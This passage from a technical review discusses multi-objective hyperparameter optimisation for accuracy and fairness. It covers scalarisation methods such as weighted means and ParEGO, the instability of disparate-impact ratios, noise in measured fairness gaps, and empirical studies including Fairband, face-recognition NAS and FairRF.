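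Among the six loan candidates, A has error rank 1 and disparity rank 6, B has 2 and 4, C has 3 and 3, D has 5 and 2, and E has 6 and 1. At w = 0.45, C has the lowest weighted mean of ranks, and adding the bad trial, which has a disparity of 0.60, doesn't change that. Under min–max normalisation with the same weight, adding that trial changes the best candidate from E to A.

A weighted mean can now find C, which was unsupported, because ranks change the spacing between points and therefore the shape of the front. Here they happen to move C out of the dent, though D stays in it. Conversely, Egele and colleagues warn that taking logarithms after min–max normalisation can turn a convex front into a non-convex one. For example, the front error + disparity = 1 is straight, but it bulges away from the origin when both axes are logarithmic.

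One experiment compared three normalisations (none, min–max with a logarithm, and ranks), each with three scalarisations, on four tuning tasks. Every combination ran ten times per task, with 200 trials per run. Ranks gave the best hypervolume with every scalarisation. The weighted mean did slightly better than the Chebyshev score, but their error bands overlapped, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The objectives were validation error and training time, and training times can differ enormously between configurations. Disparity measured as a difference in rates can't exceed 1, so ranks probably help less with that objective.

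Ranks also make it easier to penalise unacceptable trials, because the objectives always run from 0 to 1, so one penalty strength suits every problem. With the other normalisations, the same penalty was ineffective or needed careful tuning. On a task that predicts how cancer cells respond to treatment, the penalty raised the number of sufficiently accurate models from 177 to 3,454, although Egele and colleagues ran each version only once.

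With ranks, a weight no longer has a meaning outside the search. The step from A to B adds one point of error and the step from D to E adds four, but each counts as one rank. The gap in ranks between two models also grows whenever the search trains others that fall between them, so the trade-off a weight implies between error and unfairness still changes during the search. Ranks suit a developer who wants to see the whole front, but are a poor choice for one with a particular trade-off in mind.

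### Why ratios are unstable near zero

Some developers measure unfairness with a ratio called *disparate impact*, which is the unprivileged group's selection rate divided by the privileged group's. B scores 0.65 / 0.83 = 0.78. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that even under this rule, a low ratio from a small sample may not be enough evidence.

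Suppose a very strict model approves 2 of the 300 unprivileged applicants and 14 of the 700 privileged ones. The selection rates are 0.7% and 2%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points and a ratio of 0.33. One more approval in the unprivileged group raises the ratio to 0.50 but narrows the difference by only a third of a percentage point. A rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.08 to 1.5, so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination and a moderate advantage for the unprivileged group.

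The ratio is less stable when the rate in the denominator is close to zero. A model that approves 3 unprivileged applicants and 1 privileged one has a ratio of 7, and if it approves no privileged applicants, the ratio doesn't exist. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) shows more generally that as both rates approach zero, their difference can vanish while their ratio grows without limit. A search that minimises the distance of the ratio from 1 would record a disparity of 6 for the model with a ratio of 7. Under min–max normalisation, that trial would compress the disparities of all ordinary models into a small part of the range, so an equal-weight search would mostly minimise error.

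*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) reports this instability. One of its gender groups had only 69 documents, and its main method's disparate impact ratio for gender was 3.56, with a standard deviation of 0.73 across five random seeds. For ethnicity, the ratio was 1.48 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The paper therefore bases its fairness conclusions on differences rather than ratios. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) also recommends differences, after finding that ratios are very sensitive to imbalances between groups and between outcomes.

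A ratio can also improve for a bad reason. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a fairness correction brought the ratio between income groups in a lending model to almost exactly 1. The correction did this by raising the predicted default rate from under 4% to about 40% in every income quartile, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Differences can improve for the same reason, as E shows.

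Ratios can still be useful because they capture relative gaps. A gap of one percentage point is trivial between selection rates of 80% and 81% but large between 1% and 2%, and a difference treats the two alike. A developer who cares about relative gaps at low rates can use a ratio with a minimum value for the denominator, which keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large.

### How noisy is a measured gap?

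Suppose the validation data contain 1,000 repayers in the privileged group and 100 in the unprivileged group, and a model's true positive rate is 0.8 in both. The measured rates will differ by chance, and the standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 0.042

The smaller, unprivileged group contributes 91% of the variance, so doubling its number of repayers reduces the standard error to 0.031, while doubling the number of privileged repayers barely changes it.

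The signed gap averages zero over repeated samples, but disparity is its absolute value, so it averages above zero unless the gap is always zero. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times the standard error, so this perfectly fair model will show an average disparity of about 0.033. This upward bias is largest for the fairest models. With a true gap of 0.05 and the same noise, the measured disparity averages about 0.055, which is only about 0.005 too high.

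This bias doesn't affect a constant classifier. E approves everybody in any sample, so its measured gap is always zero. A useful model with equal true positive rates is therefore at a disadvantage of 0.033 against E, which can also push a search towards the useless end of the front.

For B, the average of the two absolute gaps is 0.15 with a standard error of about 0.032, while its error of 0.15 has a standard error of only 0.011. If the two kinds of noise are independent, B's equal-weight score of 0.467 on the rescaled objectives has a standard error of about 0.10, yet the scores of all five classifiers on the front lie between 0.467 and 0.55. Comparisons between models are more reliable than that standard error implies, because all the models are tested on the same applicants and so share much of the noise. Even so, the order of the scores is not very reliable.

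Noise also biases Tchebycheff scores upward, because they use a maximum. The bias is strongest when the two weighted objectives are about equal, as they are for C or D at the weights that target them. Noise therefore makes the balanced trade-offs that ParEGO was supposed to find look somewhat worse.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the upward bias affects every common summary of differences between several groups. Their correction subtracts the variance that sampling alone would produce. For two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. A measured gap of 0.05 in the example becomes √(0.0025 − 0.00176) ≈ 0.027, and any gap smaller than the standard error becomes zero. Setting small gaps to zero is sensible in a report, but less so inside a search, where it would create many ties.

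### The best of many lucky draws

If 100 configurations all have a true gap of 0.10, and their measured gaps have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.042, the smallest measured gap will be about 0.01. A developer who picks that configuration will believe it is almost perfectly fair, but will find a gap of about 0.10 on new data. Evaluating all the configurations on the same validation data makes their errors less independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

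A weighted mean with a fixed weight selects one such winner. ParEGO returns all its non-dominated trials, and each may be on the front because of lucky estimates of error, disparity or both. A sweep of weighted means has the same problem. Luck also misdirects the search, because if the best score so far was a fluke, truly better configurations may have almost no expected improvement.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrate what this does to a front. They tuned random forests and linear models by random search on a German credit dataset, with precision and recall as the objectives, and then tested the returned configurations on new data. Some of these now dominated others, so the test hypervolume depended on which ones a user would pick. They calculated an *optimistic* hypervolume from the configurations that were still undominated and a *pessimistic* one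 from the worst choices in the returned set:

| | Validation | Optimistic test | Pessimistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 trials | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 |
| Random forest, 500 trials | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 |
| Linear model, 200 trials | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| Linear model, 500 trials | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

Another 300 trials improved both fronts on the validation data. On the test data, the linear model's front got worse by either measure, and the random forest's got better only for a user who happened to choose well. After 200 trials, the random forest was better even if its user chose badly and the linear model's user chose well. After 500 trials, the two models' ranges overlapped, so the data no longer supported a ranking. The experiment used one small dataset and no fairness objective, so it shows that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how large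 it usually is.

The evidence on tuning for a single objective is more reassuring. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs to see how often a search gave up a better model for one that only looked better. It excluded runs in which tuning hardly helped. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no such loss, but in about 10% the final configuration did worse on test data than the one the search had started with. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) examined what happens when settings are chosen on the same data used to report the result, a practice textbooks forbid. It found overfitting on every benchmark, but the gain in accuracy was mild and the ranking of models rarely changed.

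Both studies concern predictive performance, which is measured on every case in the validation set. A gap between groups may depend on a hundred people or fewer, so selection bias is probably larger for disparity. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) addresses this risk by creating separate datasets for tuning, because it would otherwise have measured the parity gap many times on the same data.

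### Remedies and their costs

Five-fold cross-validation gets more validation data from the same records. It splits the data into five parts and trains five models, each tested on the part left out of its training. The disparity estimate then uses everyone in the smaller group, instead of the fifth of them in a single validation set, which can cut the standard error by up to half. Schneider and colleagues found that repeating the procedure with five different splits gave the best protection of the methods they compared. That takes 25 training runs per configuration, or 50 hours at two hours each. Weerts and colleagues also recommend giving each part the same share of every group and, where possible, collecting extra cases from very small groups without overburdening people who are already marginalised.

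When scores are noisy, a surrogate model can smooth over them instead of passing exactly through them, and the optimiser can pick its final configuration by predicted score instead of the best measured score, which may be due to luck. Neither step requires extra training runs. Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient multi-criteria optimization on noisy machine learning problems*, tuned classifiers for error and running time, and found that smoothed surrogates could beat methods that used part of their budget to repeat trials.

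Duro and colleagues adapted ParEGO. Their version, sParEGO, uses the scores of similar configurations to estimate how much a configuration's score varies, and then minimises a pessimistic value, the 90th percentile. It trains a close neighbour of every new configuration for comparison, so each step takes two trials. On a noisy test problem, ordinary ParEGO's front got worse as the search went on, while sParEGO's improved. But the test judged both by the 90th percentile, which only sParEGO was designed to minimise. On a noise-free problem with many local dips, ParEGO did slightly better, because sParEGO treated the dips as noise. Both algorithms had 5,000 evaluations, far more than most tuning budgets allow.

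The developer can set aside some data before the search, use them once to test every configuration on the returned front, and report the optimistic and pessimistic hypervolumes. This leaves less data for the search, which makes it noisier. If half of the 1,000 repayers in one group and half of the 100 in the other go into the test set, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.042 to 0.059 in each half of the data. Choosing a model by its test results reintroduces selection bias, so an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's disparity needs yet another set. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study of 118 datasets in which holding out extra data just to choose the final model made the choice worse.

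*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) describes a thorough way to estimate intervals on disparity using the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. The method resamples the data, splits each resample into training and validation parts, resamples the training part again, and refits the model each time. This gives a joint distribution of accuracy and unfairness. The developer can use it to rank configurations by risk, with a heavier penalty for being too unfair than for being fairer than required. With 20 resamples at each level, the method takes 400 training runs per configuration, so it is practical only for models that train quickly or a very short list of configurations. Resampling only the validation predictions needs no retraining, but leaves out the variation between training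 runs.

Simple bootstrap intervals can be badly wrong for summaries over many groups, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 small groups and equal true performance, the 95% intervals never contained the true value. Intervals corrected for both sources of noise contained it in more than 99% of runs. On the Adult income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that true positive rates differed by race and by age, but the corrected ones included zero. For disparate impact with two groups, *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning* (2018) derives a formula that needs no resampling but relies on large samples.

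*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents a framework called *learn-then-test*. Any search method can supply the candidates. For each one, the developer then uses fresh data to test the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds a chosen limit, and keeps the candidate only if the test rejects that hypothesis. A correction for the number of tests controls the chance of keeping a candidate whose true risk exceeds the limit. The book concentrates on settings that can change after training, such as decision thresholds, which would include separate cut-offs for each group.

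The guarantee is hard to obtain when a group is small. Suppose the bank wants a true gap of at most 0.10, accepts a 5% chance of passing any model that violates this, and has fresh data on 1,000 repayers in one group and 100 in the other. If there is only one candidate, it passes if its measured gap is below 0.031. With five candidates and the simplest correction, which divides the 5% equally among them, the gap has to be below 0.002. With twenty, even a measured gap of zero isn't enough, except for a constant classifier like E, whose gap has no sampling error.

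The bank can avoid splitting the 5% by using the validation data to rank the candidates before it sees the fresh data. It then tests each one in order at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The top candidate's measured gap still has to be below 0.031, so a bad ranking can end the procedure immediately. Data on 900 more unprivileged repayers would help much more. The bank could then test all twenty candidates with the simple correction, and any with a measured gap below about 0.05 would pass.

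## What have experiments on accuracy and fairness shown?

In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) tried both a weighted mean and ParEGO, which SMAC3 offers, to search for accurate and fair neural networks for tabular data. They tuned each network's architecture and training settings together. The models they found were much fairer than those from a search for accuracy alone, with little or no loss of accuracy. But they don't report results for the two methods separately, so the study doesn't show which is better.

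Das and Dooley built one search space for each of three types of network. The multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of layers, had 875 possible architectures. ResNet, which adds shortcuts between layers, had 350, and FT-Transformer, which adapts the design used in language models to data in tables, had 324. Every architecture also needed a learning rate, a dropout rate, a weight decay and a batch size.

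To save time, they used Hyperband, which trains many configurations briefly and continues with only the best. A full training run lasted ten epochs, or passes through the data. Hyperband could train a group of configurations for about one epoch, the best third for about three, and the best third of those for the full ten.

The experiments used Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and the 2018 Pennsylvania data from ACS-Income, a newer census dataset. Each search combined balanced accuracy with one fairness measure, which was the statistical parity difference, equal opportunity difference or average odds difference. Das and Dooley also tried disparate impact, but it is a ratio, and this made the search numerically unstable.

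Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, makes a search less likely to choose a model that gives everyone the same answer. In the loan example, B has a balanced error of 0.22 and E, which approves everybody, has 0.50. With equal weights on raw balanced error and disparity, B's score of 0.18 beats E's 0.25, whereas E won with ordinary error. In this study, many of the multilayer perceptrons gave everyone the same answer, and Das and Dooley dropped that search space from the main experiments.

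They compared networks from the remaining two search spaces with twelve existing bias-mitigation methods. Four of these methods change the training data, five change the training procedure and three change the finished model's predictions. The networks from the search did better on accuracy, statistical parity and equal opportunity. However, the comparison favours the search because the five methods that change the training procedure ran with default settings. Some of the advantage may come from tuning itself, which might have improved the other methods too.

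The comparison with a search for accuracy alone is more informative because both sides were tuned. It supports including disparity in the objective, whichever scalarisation is used.

### What "111% more fairness" measures

*Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* reports the best-known result for a weighted mean, a 111% increase in fairness with a 6% decrease in performance. The researchers, mostly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, adapted three search methods to maximise a weighted mean of performance and fairness, with a weight of 0.5 on each. FairRS uses random search. FairTPE builds on the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, which models where good and bad configurations lie and samples near the good ones. Fairband builds on Hyperband.

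A fourth version, FB-auto, adjusts the weight as Fairband runs:

weight on performance = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average fairness − average performance)

If the current configurations average 0.3 for fairness and 0.7 for performance, the weight on performance drops to 0.3 and the search shifts towards fairness. The researchers advise against using this rule with surrogate-based methods, which need a stable objective. ParEGO avoids this problem by recalculating all the old scores whenever the weight changes.

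The main test used more than 500,000 applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent. Performance was measured as recall, the share of frauds the model caught, with a false positive rate below 5%. A false positive here is an honest applicant refused an account. Fairness was measured as the lowest false positive rate in any age group divided by the highest, so 100% means all age groups have the same rate.

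Every method had the computing budget of 24 full training runs. Hyperband trains most configurations on a small part of the data, so it could try about six times as many as random search. These are the average test results over 15 runs:

| Search | Weight on performance | Fraud recall (%) | Ratio of false positive rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 1 | 68.1 | 45.0 |
| FairRS | 0.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
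| TPE | 1 | 68.5 | 33.7 |
| FairTPE | 0.5 | 59.2 | 80.0 |
| Hyperband | 1 | 68.4 | 35.2 |
| Fairband | 0.5 | 52.6 | 81.3 |
| FB-auto | adjusted | 64.0 | 74.2 |

In the headline comparison, the ratio rose from 35.2 with ordinary Hyperband to 74.2 with FB-auto, an increase of 111%, while recall fell from 68.4 to 64.0, a decrease of 6%. With Hyperband, honest applicants in the worst-treated age group were refused about 2.8 times as often as those in the best-treated group. With FB-auto, they were refused about 1.3 times as often. The FB-auto model missed 44 more of every 1,000 frauds, and the bank would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants.

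The first percentage depends partly on how disparity is measured. If disparity is defined as the distance of the ratio from 100%, it fell by 60% for the same models, from 64.8 to 25.8 points.

The same fixed weight gave quite different trade-offs in different searches. At 0.5, recall was 62.6% with FairRS and 52.6% with Fairband, so a weight doesn't determine the outcome when the search stops far from the optimum. On the validation data, FB-auto's models had a slightly better equal-weight score than Fairband's, 64.9 against 63.4, although only Fairband used that score as its objective. With 15 runs, this difference could be due to chance, or varying the weight may have helped Hyperband keep better candidates.

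The researchers justify the weighted mean by pointing to mostly convex Pareto fronts, which they found by plotting 10,000 trained configurations on each of three datasets. A plot can rule out large non-convex regions but not small ones. The experiment shows that a weighted mean can find much fairer models than a search for performance alone. The researchers tested no other scalarisation, so the experiment doesn't establish whether ParEGO would have found better models.

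### ParEGO on face recognition

In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2023) used ParEGO on a problem that takes much more computation. Their systems identify a person by finding the most similar picture in a gallery. *Error* is the share of photographs whose closest match shows somebody else. To measure fairness, they counted, for each photograph, how many pictures of other people were closer to it than the right person's picture. *Rank disparity* is the difference between the average count for men and the average count for women.

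The experiments began with 355 training runs on CelebA and VGGFace2, two large collections of face photographs. The runs covered 29 existing architectures with different loss functions, optimisers and learning rates. Among models with an error below 0.3, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A developer who picks the most accurate model therefore learns little about how fair it is.

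One architecture, the Dual Path Network (DPN), had the lowest error and was on the Pareto front for both datasets, so the researchers built the search space around it. Its basic block has three operations, with nine options for each, which gives 729 possible architectures. The search also chose the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. They ran SMAC3's ParEGO with ρ = 0.05, and Hyperband gave each configuration 25 to 100 epochs of training.

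On VGGFace2, the search produced one candidate, with an error of 3.66% and a rank disparity of 0.23. The original DPN had a lower error (3.56%) but a higher disparity (0.27), so neither dominates the other. The candidate did dominate DPN and two other architectures after standard bias-mitigation methods were applied to them.

On CelebA, the search produced three candidates:

| Candidate | Error (%) | Rank disparity | Error after label flipping (%) | Rank disparity after label flipping |
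|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC_680 | 3.22 | 1.96 | 12.42 | 4.50 |
| SMAC_000 | 3.25 | 2.18 | 5.20 | 0.03 |
| SMAC_010 | 4.14 | 2.27 | 12.27 | 5.46 |

The first candidate dominates the other two, so ParEGO effectively found one good model per dataset, although it is designed to find a range of trade-offs. A search with a fixed weight might have done the same. For the last two columns, Dooley and colleagues added a mitigation method that flips some training labels in the group with better results. It almost eliminated one model's disparity but made the other two models worse on both objectives.

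The front also changed between CelebA's validation and test sets. On the validation set, the three candidates dominated every known architecture with reasonable accuracy. On the test set, one of the original DPN models was also on the front, though few developers would want it because its error was about 13%, compared with 3 to 4% for the new models. The change still illustrates how noise affects which models end up on a front. Some of the known architectures also varied widely between random seeds.

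Dooley and colleagues compared SMAC3's result on VGGFace2 with those of two methods that don't combine accuracy and fairness into one score. SMAC3's model had an accuracy of 96.3% and a rank disparity of 0.23. The model from the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II had 86.8% and 0.60, and the one from a method called MO-ASHA had 95.2% and 0.41. SMAC3's model was best on four of the five fairness measures and worst on the fifth, the ratio of men's to women's error rates.

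The differences are large, but they come from one model per method. The whole project took more than 88,000 GPU hours, which explains why nobody repeated the searches. The methods also differ in more than the scalarisation, since SMAC3 uses a surrogate model to choose configurations and the other two don't.

### Changing only the score

*Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (Schmucker, Donini and colleagues, 2020) compared ParEGO with Random Weights, a simplified version that follows the same steps but scores the trials by a weighted mean. This came close to a fair test, which would keep the surrogate and data the same and change only how the search combines the objectives.

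Schmucker and colleagues tuned seven settings of XGBoost and ten of a small neural network on Adult and COMPAS. The objectives were error and the statistical parity gap. Each method had 80 trials and ran with five random seeds. The comparison also included random search and more elaborate methods based on hypervolume or information gain. All the methods reached very similar hypervolumes, and the researchers were surprised at how well random search and Random Weights did.

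However, hypervolume was an insensitive measure in this test because the reference point was an error of 1 and a disparity of 1. With that reference point, the five classifiers on the front of the loan example have a hypervolume of 0.8477, and E alone accounts for 90% of it. Removing C and D lowers it to 0.8447, a loss of 0.35%. With the closer reference point used earlier, removing them lowers the hypervolume by almost a third. Two searches in this test could therefore find very different trade-offs and still have nearly the same hypervolume, and five seeds would hardly be enough to tell them apart.

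The same study included four synthetic functions with two settings each and 100 trials per run. The elaborate methods mostly did better on these, but random search and Random Weights did about as well on KNO1 and VLMOP2. Random Weights could do well on VLMOP2 even though a weighted mean targets only the two ends of its front, because hypervolume counts every trial, including those the search made on its way to the ends. With only two settings, even random trials cover the space quite well.

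The two programs may also have differed in more than the score. On the synthetic functions, Random Weights took 2 to 3 seconds to choose each trial and ParEGO took 19 to 25 seconds, although ParEGO's score needs little extra arithmetic. This gap matters when a model trains in seconds, as small models on Adult do, but is negligible when training takes hours.

The most direct comparison found no clear difference between the two scalarisations on fairness tasks, but it could easily have missed one. It is also six years old and didn't include BoTorch's version of ParEGO with separate surrogates.

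### A hundred weights for each configuration

Schmucker and colleagues then combined both scores with Hyperband. This version has no surrogate. It draws configurations at random and uses the score only to decide which ones to train further. Each configuration gets its own 100 random weights, and its score is the lowest value across them.

Taking the lowest of 100 values changes both scores a lot. For a given configuration, the weighted mean is linear in w, so it is lowest at either the smallest or the largest of the 100 weights. The smallest of 100 random weights is about 0.01 on average. The lowest weighted mean is therefore close to the smaller objective, and the larger one has little effect.

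The Tchebycheff score is lowest where its two weighted parts are equal. Leaving out the small ρ term, this gives

lowest score = error × disparity / (error + disparity)

On the rescaled values from the loan example, the two rules give roughly these scores:

| Candidate | Weighted mean, lowest of 100 | Tchebycheff score, lowest of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.25 |
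| D | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Both rules rank the models at the two ends of the front first and the balanced models C and D near the bottom. The weighted mean gives D almost the same score as F, which isn't on the front. Any model with zero disparity gets a score of about zero, however inaccurate it is, so Hyperband would keep training classifiers that approve everybody. ParEGO avoids this by using one weight at a time, so C and D can rank first at some weights. We can therefore learn little about ParEGO's own search from the experiments with Hyperband.

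Even so, both Hyperband versions reached larger hypervolumes than the surrogate-based methods in much less time. Part of the speed came from running several configurations in parallel, but Hyperband kept its lead in a later comparison without parallel runs. On these small models, stopping bad configurations early seems to have helped more than using a surrogate.

In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to ASHA, a relative of Hyperband that gives a machine new work as soon as it is free instead of waiting for a whole group to finish. They compared five ways of deciding which configurations to continue. Three were scalarisations, again with 100 weights per configuration: the weighted mean, ParEGO's score and Zhang and Golovin's hypervolume score. The other two compare configurations directly by sorting them into successive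 fronts and, within each front, preferring those far from the others. One uses the rule from NSGA-II, and the other is called EpsNet. Dooley and colleagues' MO-ASHA comes from this paper.

On Adult, they tuned a neural network with ten settings in ten 30-minute runs. NSGA-II's rule and EpsNet had the largest hypervolumes, followed by Zhang and Golovin's score, the weighted mean and, lastly, ParEGO's score. Random search was competitive at the start and again at the end.

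Schmucker and colleagues attribute the poor results of linear scalarisation to the concave front (one that bulges away from the origin). This explanation doesn't fit the ranking, because ParEGO did worse than the weighted mean, even though its score is the one that can reach points on a concave front. Taking the lowest of 100 scores explains more. It also fits their results on another task, with error and prediction time as objectives, where the scalarised versions concentrated on very fast models and missed slower, more accurate ones.

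The finding of a concave front also needs careful interpretation, since it appears to contradict the convex fronts in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*. The two studies used different datasets and fairness measures. More importantly, the 2021 study plotted ranks instead of raw values. Converting values to ranks can create or remove a concave section, so we can't tell from the plot whether the front of raw error and disparity was concave.

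For a developer with a definite target, the choice among these rules made almost no difference. The most accurate models with a statistical parity gap of at most 0.1 had these average errors:

| Rule for continuing a configuration | Error | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random search (no early stopping) | 0.166 | 0.005 |
| Weighted mean | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| ParEGO's score | 0.167 | 0.003 |
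| Zhang and Golovin's score | 0.164 | 0.002 |
| NSGA-II's rule | 0.165 | 0.003 |
| EpsNet | 0.166 | 0.004 |

The whole range is 0.3 percentage points, with random search in the middle. Adult is an easy dataset for this purpose because many configurations satisfy the limit with similar accuracy. In the 2020 study, Hyperband with a weighted mean also performed about as well as a search with the limit built in.

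### Later studies

Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2024), in *Fair and green hyperparameter optimization*, compared the 2020 Hyperband method with two methods that use expected hypervolume improvement, their own FanG-HPO and one included in BoTorch. These two methods save computation by evaluating some configurations on half of the data. The experiment covered four datasets, with four types of model on each and ten runs per combination. Hyperband tried 200 configurations, and the other methods then got the same total budget.

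The results depended on the type of model. With neural networks and XGBoost, both hypervolume methods overtook the scalarised one on all four datasets. With random forests, the scalarised method stayed ahead, though BoTorch's method caught up on one dataset. With support vector machines, FanG-HPO was always among the best and the other two had no clear order. The random forests and support vector machines had only two settings to tune, compared with ten and seven for the other models. Random draws cover two settings well, so a surrogate improves the search less.

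That pattern suggests that the surrogate mattered at least as much as how each method handled the two objectives. The scalarised method picked its configurations at random, while both of its rivals used surrogates. Candelieri and colleagues therefore give evidence against one program, not against scalarisation in general.

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) uses SMAC's version of ParEGO to choose whole pipelines, including how to prepare the data, whether to apply a bias-mitigation step and which classifier to train. Its fairness measures compare groups defined by both gender and race, such as Black women. This can reveal gaps that neither attribute shows alone, but the groups are smaller, so the measured gaps are noisier.

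One experiment tested whether human knowledge helps the search. Experts can write rules such as "the mitigation step must come first", and the program proposes further rules from patterns in its own results. ParEGO ran for an hour with and without such rules on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS. On Adult and COMPAS, using both kinds of rule gave the largest hypervolume, and the experts' rules helped most in the first ten minutes. On German Credit, all versions performed about equally. Since every version used ParEGO, the gains came from shrinking the search space.

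d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, do without a scalarisation. They use NSGA-II to tune random forests for accuracy and statistical parity. Besides five ordinary settings, each configuration specifies a share of the sensitive attributes in the training data to flip, for example from male to female. Flipping half of them at random turns the attribute into noise, so the forest can't learn anything from it directly. There are only 13,230 possible configurations, and random forests train quickly, which suits an evolutionary algorithm that needs many trials.

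An experiment compared FairRF with 26 alternatives on 11 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. FairRF made the underlying classifiers significantly fairer with similar predictive performance, and its improvements were more consistent across fairness measures than those of existing mitigation methods. The experiment demonstrates that a search can handle the two objectives without weights. Like the HAMLET4Fairness study, it did not compare a weighted mean with ParEGO.

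### The studies side by side

In the last column, "nearly" means that the methods were meant to differ only in the score but probably also differed in their software.

| Study | How it combined the objectives | Data | Budget | Result | Isolates the scalarisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and Dooley | Weighted mean and ParEGO | Adult, COMPAS, ACS-Income | Hyperband, 1–10 epochs per model | Fairer than a search for accuracy alone; better than 12 mitigation methods | No, results not separated |
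| *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* | Weighted mean, fixed or adjusted weight | Bank account fraud, plus three public datasets | 24 full training runs; 15 repeats | Ratio of false positive rates up from 35% to 74%, recall down from 68% to 64% | No, weighted means only |
| Dooley and colleagues | ParEGO, ρ = 0.05 | CelebA, VGGFace2 | Hyperband, 25–100 epochs per model; one search per dataset | More accurate and mostly fairer than NSGA-II and MO-ASHA | No, search methods differ |
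| Schmucker and colleagues, 2020, with surrogates | Random linear weights, ParEGO and others | Adult, COMPAS, four synthetic functions | 80 trials (100 on synthetic functions); 5 seeds | Very similar hypervolumes on the fairness tasks | Nearly, but the measure was insensitive |
| Schmucker and colleagues, 2020, with Hyperband | Lowest of 100 weighted means or ParEGO scores | Adult, COMPAS | Up to 200 epochs or 256 boosting rounds per model; 5 seeds | Both faster than surrogate-based searches | Not for ParEGO's own search |
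| Schmucker and colleagues, 2021 | Lowest of 100 scores, three kinds; two rules without scores | Adult, plus tasks without fairness | 30 minutes on Adult; 10 runs | Rules without scores best, ParEGO's score worst | Not for ParEGO's own search |
| Candelieri and colleagues | Scalarised Hyperband; expected hypervolume improvement | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Law School | Cost of 200 Hyperband configurations; 10 runs | Hypervolume methods better for neural networks and XGBoost | No, surrogates differ too |
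| Giovanelli and colleagues | ParEGO | German Credit, Adult, COMPAS | 60 minutes | Rules about pipelines helped on two of three datasets | No, ParEGO throughout |
| d'Alosio and colleagues | None (NSGA-II) | 11 combinations of dataset and attribute | Fixed number of generations | Fairer than the base classifiers with similar performance | No scalarisation |

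## Should the trade-off be fixed before the search or chosen after it?

A bank that weights the rescaled objectives equally gets B. A bank that maps the whole front gets all five classifiers, A to E, and has to choose among them. A bank that asks for the lowest error with disparity of at most 0.10 gets D, which no weighted mean can select. Only D and E meet that limit, and D makes fewer mistakes.

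Other limits select the other classifiers on the front:

| Limit on disparity | Classifier selected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 or higher | A | 0.14 |
| 0.15 to just under 0.18 | B | 0.15 |
| 0.12 to just under 0.15 | C | 0.18 |
| 0.09 to just under 0.12 | D | 0.20 |
| Under 0.09 | E | 0.24 |

Minimizing error under a limit on disparity can find any classifier on the front, whatever the front's shape. If the limit equals that classifier's disparity, no other classifier can meet the limit with a lower error, because one that did would dominate it. A limit also needs no rescaling, so an early trial with a disparity of 0.60 doesn't affect which classifier is chosen.

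Ties are a minor problem. Classifier G from earlier, with an error of 0.20 and a disparity of 0.10, meets the limit and has the same error as D, so a search could return G even though D dominates it. The developer can fix this by choosing the tied classifier with the lowest disparity. The jumps in the table are a bigger problem. Tightening the limit from 0.09 to 0.08 switches the bank from D to a classifier that approves everybody.

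### Searching within a limit

FairBO, the method that Perrone and colleagues introduced, adapts Bayesian optimisation to this task. It fits one Gaussian process to error and another to disparity. It calculates the expected improvement in error over the best trial that meets the limit, then multiplies this by the probability that the new configuration will meet the limit too:

constrained EI(x) = EI(x) × P(disparity(x) ≤ limit)

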